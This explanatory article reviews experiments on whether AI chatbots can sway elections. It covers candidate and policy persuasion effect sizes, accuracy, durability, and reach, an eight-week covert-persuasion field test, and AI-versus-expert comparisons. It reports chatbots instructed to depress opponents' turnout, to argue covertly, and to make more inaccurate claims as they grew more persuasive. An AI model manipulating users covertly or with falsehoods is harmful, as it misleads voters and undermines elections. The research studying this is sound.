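# Do the Chatbot Persuasion Experiments Show That AI Can Sway Elections? Critiques and Readings

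## What the two studies did and what their numbers mean

Political persuasion by chatbot is the attempt to change people's votes or policy views through a typed conversation with an AI system. These systems are large language models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer in fluent prose. Political scientists have long studied persuasion by advertisements, leaflets and canvassers, and have mostly found that it changes few minds in national elections. A chatbot can answer objections, which an advertisement cannot, and one program can talk with far more people at once than a canvasser can.

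In December 2025 two research teams, with some members in common, published large experiments on chatbot persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested chatbots on British policy questions (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Science). Both teams found that conversations averaging under ten minutes moved opinions. Few commentators dispute that finding. The disagreement is about what it means for real elections, where nobody pays voters to talk to a chatbot or assigns them to one, and much of it concerns what the numbers measure.

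### The candidate experiments

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans from two online survey panels. Participants rated their preference between the presidential candidates on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), stated how likely they were to vote, and named the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about eight minutes, then gave the ratings again. About six weeks later, 1,936 of the participants (84%) answered a follow-up survey.

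The researchers told the chatbot to raise support for its candidate, and to make supporters of that candidate more likely to vote and opponents less likely. They also told it to be respectful and fact-based, and gave it the participant's earlier ratings. Accounts differ on what the participants knew. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, states that they were aware the AI would try to persuade them. According to the peer-review file for the article, under its earlier title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. People may well listen differently to a partner they believe to be neutral.

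Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran a version in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, this time with a control group. The table gives the main results in scale points, meaning points on the 0 to 100 rating.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Difference in scale points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
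| United States | 2,306 | pro-Trump against pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 1,530 | pro-Poilievre against pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 2,118 | pro-Nawrocki against pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents of the measure | 99 | chatbot against control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | chatbot against control group | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |
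| Massachusetts, everyone else | 193 | "vote yes" against "vote no" chatbot | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

The three candidate experiments had no control group, so their headline figures measure the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots. In Canada, the chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved people 4.6 points towards Carney, and the chatbot for the Conservative, Pierre Poilievre, moved people 5.2 points the other way. Canada's headline figure of ten points is roughly the sum of the two. The pattern was the same in Poland, with shifts of about 5.2 points in each direction. A campaign whose chatbot faced no rival would therefore gain about half the headline figure, or about one and a half points in the United States.

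The Canadian and Polish figures also come from only part of each sample. The standard chatbot talked to 766 Canadians and 523 Poles, and the rest talked to versions the researchers had restricted in some way.

Opposition voters, who initially preferred the candidate the chatbot argued against, moved more than supporters did. Supporters had little room to move because many had already placed themselves at the end of the scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots changed the stated vote of about one in ten opposition voters. For the United States, news reports often cite a shift of 3.9 scale points among opposition voters but differ on whether these were Trump's supporters or Harris's. The regression in the paper's supplement suggests they were Trump's. Based on its coefficients, the gap between the two chatbots is about 3.7 points for someone who started one standard deviation closer to Trump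 than the average participant, and 2.1 points for someone equally far towards Harris. Trump supporters could hardly move further towards Trump, so the pro-Harris chatbot probably accounts for most of the wider gap.

The reason the American effect was so much smaller is not settled. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so further facts added little. The topic of conversation also accounts for some of the difference. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, and the gap in those was only about 2 points, against 3.8 in those about policy (a difference that is just statistically significant). All the Canadian and Polish conversations were about policy, so the like-for-like comparison is 3.8 points with ten, and most of the difference remains unexplained.

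### The policy experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot more or less persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three survey experiments with British adults, using 19 language models, including several of the most advanced at the time, and 707 political positions balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants is a count of responses, which came from 42,357 people according to the methods section, because many took part in more than one experiment. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the commentary that Nature printed alongside the Lin paper, repeats the larger figure as a count of people.

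The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 scale points, and by 15.2 among participants who had disagreed with the chatbot's position at the start. The largest additional gains came from post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on text. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training had effects 3.5 points apart. The researchers also tried their own post-training. They built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would persuade best, and sent the participant the reply it chose. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for models with openly available weights, but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference.

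The chatbot's instructions also affected how much it moved opinion. A chatbot told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than just telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

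Model size and personalisation, which had worried many observers, contributed less. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and among commercial models alone there was no reliable relationship. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of persuasive effect when they stopped their chatbot from tailoring its arguments.

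### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density account for an estimated 44% of the variation in effect between the conditions they tested. Across types of instruction, the correlation between density and persuasion is 0.77, but its interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99).

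Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the opposed chatbots fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. A referee fairly objected that the instruction also barred the chatbot from rational argument and critical thinking. The experiment shows that reasoned, factual argument accounts for much of the effect, but it cannot separate the facts from the reasoning.

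Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings they had compared with those of professionals. Accuracy fell as the chatbots became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

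The studies do not show that inaccuracy makes a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the Lin experiments, chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries but were no more effective than those for their opponents. David Rand, an author of both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

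### What remained after a month

Both teams report that more than a third of the effect lasted at least a month. The British evidence is firmer. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

The American estimate is less direct. Lin and colleagues tested how well each person's change right after the conversation predicted their change at follow-up. The coefficient was 0.34, or 0.25 on the cautious assumption that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old opinion. A simpler test compares the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up. By then, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In stated votes, a gap of 3.0 percentage points remained for Harris and almost none for Trump. Lin and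 colleagues use simulations to argue that this simpler test is too weak to detect a small effect in a reduced sample, but they acknowledge that their preferred method is correlational. The American follow-up is consistent with lasting persuasion but doesn't establish it on its own.

### Scale points and votes

Scale points are easy to mistake for percentage points of the vote, because Hackenburg and colleagues call points on their agreement scale "percentage points." One of Nature's referees noted that someone who drops from 100 to 98 loses two scale points but will vote exactly as before. Someone who starts near 50, however, may switch sides after a very small shift.

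Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would choose if the election took place that day. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, 2.1 percentage points more of them chose Harris (interval 1.2 to 3.1), or about two more people in every hundred. After talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, 1.4 points more chose Trump (0.6 to 2.3). The standard Canadian chatbots produced larger gains of 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

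These figures describe how participants said they would vote, and the American analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance. For ethical reasons, they told participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid affecting the real result, so there is no record of how anyone actually voted. Talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbots did not measurably discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, although the researchers had instructed them to try.

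### The comparison with advertising

Vargiu and Nai, who had also refereed the Lin paper, describe its American effect of two to three scale points as "larger than the average effect of political advertising". They take their estimate that advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point from a 2017 article by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which pools field experiments on campaign contact (randomised trials in people's ordinary lives). They also cite a 2020 article by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, which reports 59 randomised experiments with campaign advertisements and finds small effects whatever the message or audience. The 2020 article is the better match because its participants, like those who talked to the chatbots, saw the material as part of a survey.

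However, the two-to-three-point figure is the gap between two opposed chatbots on a rating scale, whereas the advertising estimate concerns votes. Measured in votes, a single American chatbot gained between one and two percentage points, compared with less than one for advertising. The difference is not large, and the interval for the pro-Trump chatbot includes values below one.

The authors nearly conceded this during peer review. Replying to a referee, they drafted a passage for their discussion section saying that their effects were "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the American race. In the next round, the same referee asked them to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". Both exchanges are in the peer-review file. The much larger Canadian and Polish effects make a stronger case for the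 chatbots, but both advertising studies cover American campaigns, so they provide no benchmark for those countries.

Policy questions need their own benchmark. Most voters have a settled view of a presidential candidate but have thought far less about any particular proposal on housing or transport, so almost any competent message will move them further on the proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word text by GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 6.1 scale points. A conversation with the same model added 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A nine- or ten-point shift on a policy looks enormous compared with the fraction of a percentage point that an advertisement gains a presidential candidate, but it is about 50% larger than the shift from a short written argument on the same kind of issue.

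## Whether the effects would carry over to ordinary voters

How much a campaign chatbot could change an election depends on how much a conversation sways a voter and how many voters would have one. The 2025 experiments measured only the first, because the researchers decided who talked to a chatbot. Critics doubt that conversations would sway voters as much in a real campaign, and that many voters would have them. They have much stronger evidence for the second doubt.

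### Volunteers from paid panels

The participants had joined online panels and answered surveys for money. One of Nature's referees argued, in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, especially when they expect to complete a task. In a real campaign, distraction, cynicism or reluctance might weaken the effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, listed self-selection first among the Lin study's limits. Gayo Avello said of the British study that paying participants took it further from real conditions, and that results from one country may not hold in another.

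Lin and colleagues accepted the referee's point and drafted a caveat for their discussion section. They wrote that people who join panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than those who don't, and that getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all would be "a major challenge", particularly with opposition voters.

Their reply to the referee also suggests how much the make-up of the sample matters. They looked for groups that responded differently and found no sign that gender, education or race made a difference, though older participants may have been persuaded less. Politically involved people were consistently persuaded less, and people who trust AI were persuaded more. The effect was still statistically significant among the politically involved and among those with little trust in AI. A panel with too many AI enthusiasts would therefore exaggerate the effect, but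 it would probably not disappear among a more sceptical public. However, even the most distrustful participants had agreed to take the survey, so the analysis leaves out people who would have refused.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison between people recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel, and people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Judging by the transcripts, the panel members were more persuadable or more willing to engage. The study had no measure of how far the Meta users' opinions moved, so the size of the gap is unknown.

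### Knowing that the chatbot wants to persuade

Participants gave informed consent and knew they were talking to an AI, which Gayo Avello counts as another departure from campaign conditions. In the same collection of reactions, however, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, considers the measured effects "likely conservative" for two reasons. People may trust a chatbot more when it is built into a search engine or messaging app than they would in an experiment. Real exposure is also continuous and cumulative, whereas the experiments measured the effect of one brief exchange.

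Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them seems, by itself, to make little difference to people's responses. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told some participants outright that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group. The effect was 1.8 points weaker than in the standard version, a difference small enough to be chance (the interval ran from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger). Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference between a chatbot that identified itself as an AI and one that posed as a human.

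Believing that the chatbot is on the other side matters more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%. This is a problem for the candidate experiments, where the researchers had described the AI as neutral. A campaign's own chatbot would openly support a candidate, and the opposition voters who moved most in the experiments would have the most reason to distrust it. A 28% reduction would still leave most of the effect, but open advocacy for a disliked candidate could reduce persuasion more than a warning about bias.

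In everyday use, chatbots do not seem to persuade people much unless someone has told them to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models moved people's opinions when instructed to argue a side, but not in ordinary informational conversations. The estimate for those conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

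### Stated opinions and actual behaviour

The same Nature referee regretted that the researchers had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The researchers had a good ethical reason, since an experiment could record changed votes only by changing them, but evidence about real behaviour is still missing.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing behaviour. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Over about seven minutes, a chatbot tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to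 receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations affected what people did as well as their survey answers. They raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about eight pence more out of a small bonus. In the second, the share who directed a charity payment to it rather than an alternative rose by 6.1 points.

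Attitude change did not predict action. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the chatbot use every technique.

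These correlations compare a handful of conditions, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, so the experiments could easily have missed a real relationship. An exploratory analysis is more relevant to elections. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. If voting works the same way, a chatbot may be better at getting a candidate's supporters to vote than at winning over opponents, and the headline figures for opposition voters would be a poor guide to its value.

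Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. Participants could do it within minutes of the request, during a survey they were being paid to take. A vote may be weeks away, and more than half of the attitude change has usually faded by then.

### Getting voters into a conversation

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A voter must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly all research on AI persuasion concerns the second step, while campaigns spend much of their money on the first.

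The first experiments compared chatbots with video when people had no choice about exposure. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The effect of each on support was about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points a month later. A second experiment, with real campaign advertisements on three issues, also found no advantage for the chatbot. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements.

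The 2025 paper then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1%, which reduced the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter would cost $100.

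The cost estimates for the chatbot cover three ways of finding people to talk to and are based on the whole survey effect carrying over to ordinary voters. They range from $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper than advertising. The table adds two rows, marked "recalculated", that replace the full effect with the median expert's 14%.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Share of survey effect kept | Cost per persuaded voter |
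|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement (recalculated) | $0.05 | 14% | about $7 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific (recalculated) | $2.39 | 14% | about $340 |

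The chatbot's advantage depends entirely on the researchers' choice of assumptions, as they partly acknowledge. Treating chatbots and advertisements somewhat differently is reasonable, since a person who types replies is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But with the median expert's figure for advertisements, the chatbot does worse than they do even if it keeps its full effect. The Meta estimates are also generous because they count anyone who typed even one message, whereas the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. The "voters" in these figures are people who changed their minds about a policy, and fewer of them would change their vote.

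The number of people willing to talk to the chatbot is a harder limit than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (just under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, again assuming the full effect survives. Prolific's entire American membership, about 110,000 people, would yield 5,500 votes.

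The 2026 midterm elections provided early evidence of how many voters chatbots engage in practice. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to hold text-message conversations with voters. A partner at one company selling the service told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). These figures imply that between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have a sustained conversation, though the partner has a commercial interest in the service. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters answered the chatbot at all.

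Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results and finds none. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements are a different medium and an effect of a few hundredths of a point would be undetectable given a four-point polling error. The response rates are more informative. They are consistent with the view of the Oxford researcher Felix Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), that getting people's attention is itself a serious obstacle.

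### A worked example

A rough calculation might assume that a campaign's chatbot has a real conversation with 5% of voters, that each conversation raises the candidate's share of the vote among those people by 2 percentage points, and that a third of the change lasts until election day. The candidate's overall share would then rise by about 0.03 percentage points. The second and third assumptions are close to what the American experiment found. The first is well above the 0.5–2% of people who, according to the vendor, held a sustained conversation during the midterm campaign.

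0.05 × 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.03 percentage points

The estimated gain is about three extra votes in every 10,000. A shift of 6 points, closer to the Canadian results, would raise it to about 10. Either gain could decide an extremely close race, but few races are that close, and a rival's chatbot could cancel it.

The multiplication is valid only if the 5% who talk to the chatbot respond like the average participant in the experiment. Suppose a conversation would shift half of all voters by 4 points and the other half not at all, so that the average is still 2 points. The total doubles to about 0.07 points if everyone who opts in comes from the first half, and falls to zero if they all come from the second. The calculation requires the average effect among people who would choose the conversation, which an experiment that assigns conversations to everyone cannot measure.

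The evidence on who is most easily persuaded suggests that the experiments could overstate or understate the effect on ordinary voters. Opposition voters, whose views have the most room to shift, have the least reason to chat with the other side's chatbot. People who are deeply involved in politics probably answer campaign messages more often, but they were persuaded less in the experiments. Both patterns would make the real effect smaller. However, people who trust AI are likely to be both more willing to talk and easier to persuade, which would make it larger. A campaign could also start its conversations in the last few days before the vote, when the effect would have little time to fade.

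### The eight-week field experiment

A field experiment measures exposure and persuasion together, so the two don't have to be estimated separately and multiplied. The most relevant one so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot built to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

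Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-way question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot "cannot force users into overt persuasion".

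The third arm makes the result persuasive because an assigned conversation moved the participants at least as much as in earlier studies, which shows that they were not unusually stubborn. The small effect in the first arm must therefore come from how people encountered the arguments. At least over two months, that small effect also counts against Quattrociocchi's suggestion that continuous exposure would add up to a larger effect than the experiments found.

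How far the finding extends depends on how often the topic came up. If most people mentioned the policy once or twice in eight weeks, the experiment mainly shows that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but if they mentioned it every few days, it shows that covert argument in passing is weak. The difference matters for an election campaign, when voters might ask about the candidates far more often than about one economic policy. The two persuasive arms also differ in timing, because the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. Its effect therefore had less time to fade than the effects of covert arguments made in the first few weeks.

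The experiment's closest real-world counterpart is a company, or someone with influence over one, slanting a chatbot people already use. It does not test a campaign that contacts voters with its own chatbot. The company would not need to recruit anyone. If an estimate as small as one percentage point reflects a real change, the same change across all users of a popular chatbot would be about thirty times the 0.03 points in the worked example. However, it would be a change in opinion on one policy and would move fewer votes.

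## Whether the findings show superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Tadepalli, who cites the prediction, reports that writers on the risks of advanced AI feared such a system could weaken elections and democratic institutions. They also feared that an AI that could not yet act in the world by itself might talk people into acting for it. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), listed reasons to expect an AI to surpass a dedicated human persuader. For example, it can draft many replies and send the best one, and it doesn't tire or worry about its reputation.

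"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that a system changes more minds per conversation than the best human persuaders, or that it has more influence on society than humans can. Either can be true without the other, because influence on society also depends on how many people the system reaches. A chatbot no better than an average canvasser could have a great deal of influence if it held a hundred million conversations. Much of the dispute comes from people using evidence about individual conversations to draw conclusions about influence on society.

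### Argyle's verdict on the 2025 studies

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a Science commentary on the two studies, Purdue University political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) concluded that AI is "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. Argyle reasoned from what was already known, that party loyalty, vote choice and views on highly charged issues resist change, whereas opinions on obscure policies are fairly flexible. The chatbots followed the same pattern, doing worse on candidates than on policies, worse on a candidate's personality than on the candidate's positions, and worst in the polarised United States.

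*Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, a news report on the Science study, went further and said the idea of superhuman persuasion had crumbled under testing. Its first piece of evidence was that the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than small ones. That is a reason to doubt that scale alone will produce much better persuaders, but it does not show how existing models compare with people.

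Neither study could show whether AI is more persuasive than humans, because neither included a human persuader. Argyle's evidence shows that some listeners are hard to persuade, and a skilled human would have met the same resistance. "Likely not superhuman" was a reasonable guess in December 2025, and researchers have since tested it directly.

### From parity to an advantage over experts

Older comparisons suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

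This average combines very different comparisons. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages and only five from conversations. Results varied widely between studies, and Tadepalli attributes most of that variation to the model, the format and the topic, which would explain why newer models in live conversation do better. The meta-analysis only weakly supports this attribution. None of the three factors was significant when tested alone. A statistical model combining them explained most of the variation, but it fitted five coefficients and an intercept to 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted.

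One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), already found an AI more persuasive than humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders with a financial incentive each tried to steer people towards particular answers in an online quiz, and Claude was more successful whether the answer was right or wrong. Its advantage shrank over repeated interactions, however, because Claude became less persuasive and the humans did not.

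In the comparison with campaign advertisements that Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, newer chatbots were more persuasive than the ads. In the first of two experiments, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. In the team's earlier experiment on the same issue, an older chatbot and a video had each raised support by about 13 points, so the gap seems to have opened because the chatbots improved.

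The experiments offer only a limited comparison between frontier models and human campaigners. Three of the seven models, including GPT-5, were never compared with an advertisement because they appeared only in the second experiment, which had none. On the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study. A chatbot that writes about 600 words over seven turns also has far more opportunity to persuade than a video lasting under a minute. The experiments show that the chatbot is a stronger campaign tool than the video once someone is paying attention, but they do not compare it with a skilled person having the same conversation.

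### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants from Prolific. The 295 human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a typed conversation about it, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

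The researchers let the human experts prepare in advance and compete for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose their issues and held practice conversations. The 19 canvassers, whose careers had typically included around 10,000 conversations, received the issues a week ahead.

The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 or 6.0 scale points, depending on whether the analysis pools the experiments or compares conversations within one of them. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5). No human persuader in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average.

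In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Scale points behind the unrestricted AI |
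|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI tied. The first row comes from a different experiment than the next two, so the drop from 6.0 to 4.1 points may not be due to coaching alone.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The firm's real campaigns had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, so the experiment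 tested a much smaller decision than canvassers usually ask for. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or facial expressions to persuade participants.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word "superpersuasion" in his headline about the study (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). The word is justified for typed conversations with strangers. Whether it applies more widely depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the typical professional from the peak human level, and gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion as one example of the peak. A champion debater typing anonymously is a strong opponent but falls well short of that level. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians, salespeople or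 negotiators might do better, as might persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

### How much of the advantage is speed

The tie suggests that the AI's advantage comes from writing more, and faster. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, but only about 12 when held to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

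Claim counts may predict persuasion less well outside these experiments. When Chen and colleagues told chatbots to rely on information, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other three models became slightly more persuasive.

The experiment's rules may also explain some of the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker would normally have prepared answers ready to send. An experiment that allowed prepared answers would show how much of the AI's lead remains against a well-equipped human team.

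Even if speed explains the whole advantage, AI is still the better persuader, since no campaign would slow its chatbot down to match human speed. But this explanation weakens the more frightening idea that AI has found a psychological technique unknown to humans. The evidence suggests that AI uses familiar methods but is very fast and well informed.

Much of the lead also faded over time. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

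### Why skill in conversation may not become influence

Sceptics accept most of these results. They argue that people are hard to persuade in large numbers, attention is scarce, and rival messages compete, so a gain in persuasive skill need not produce a similar gain in influence.

The difficulty of mass persuasion is clearest for lasting changes of mind. Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three other political scientists predict that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult. The fading of effects in the expert experiments supports these predictions, as do the small effects on Americans in the candidate experiments. The immediate effects of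 more than ten points on policy questions do not, so the premise that mass persuasion is difficult holds better for presidential candidates than for a referendum on an unfamiliar proposal.

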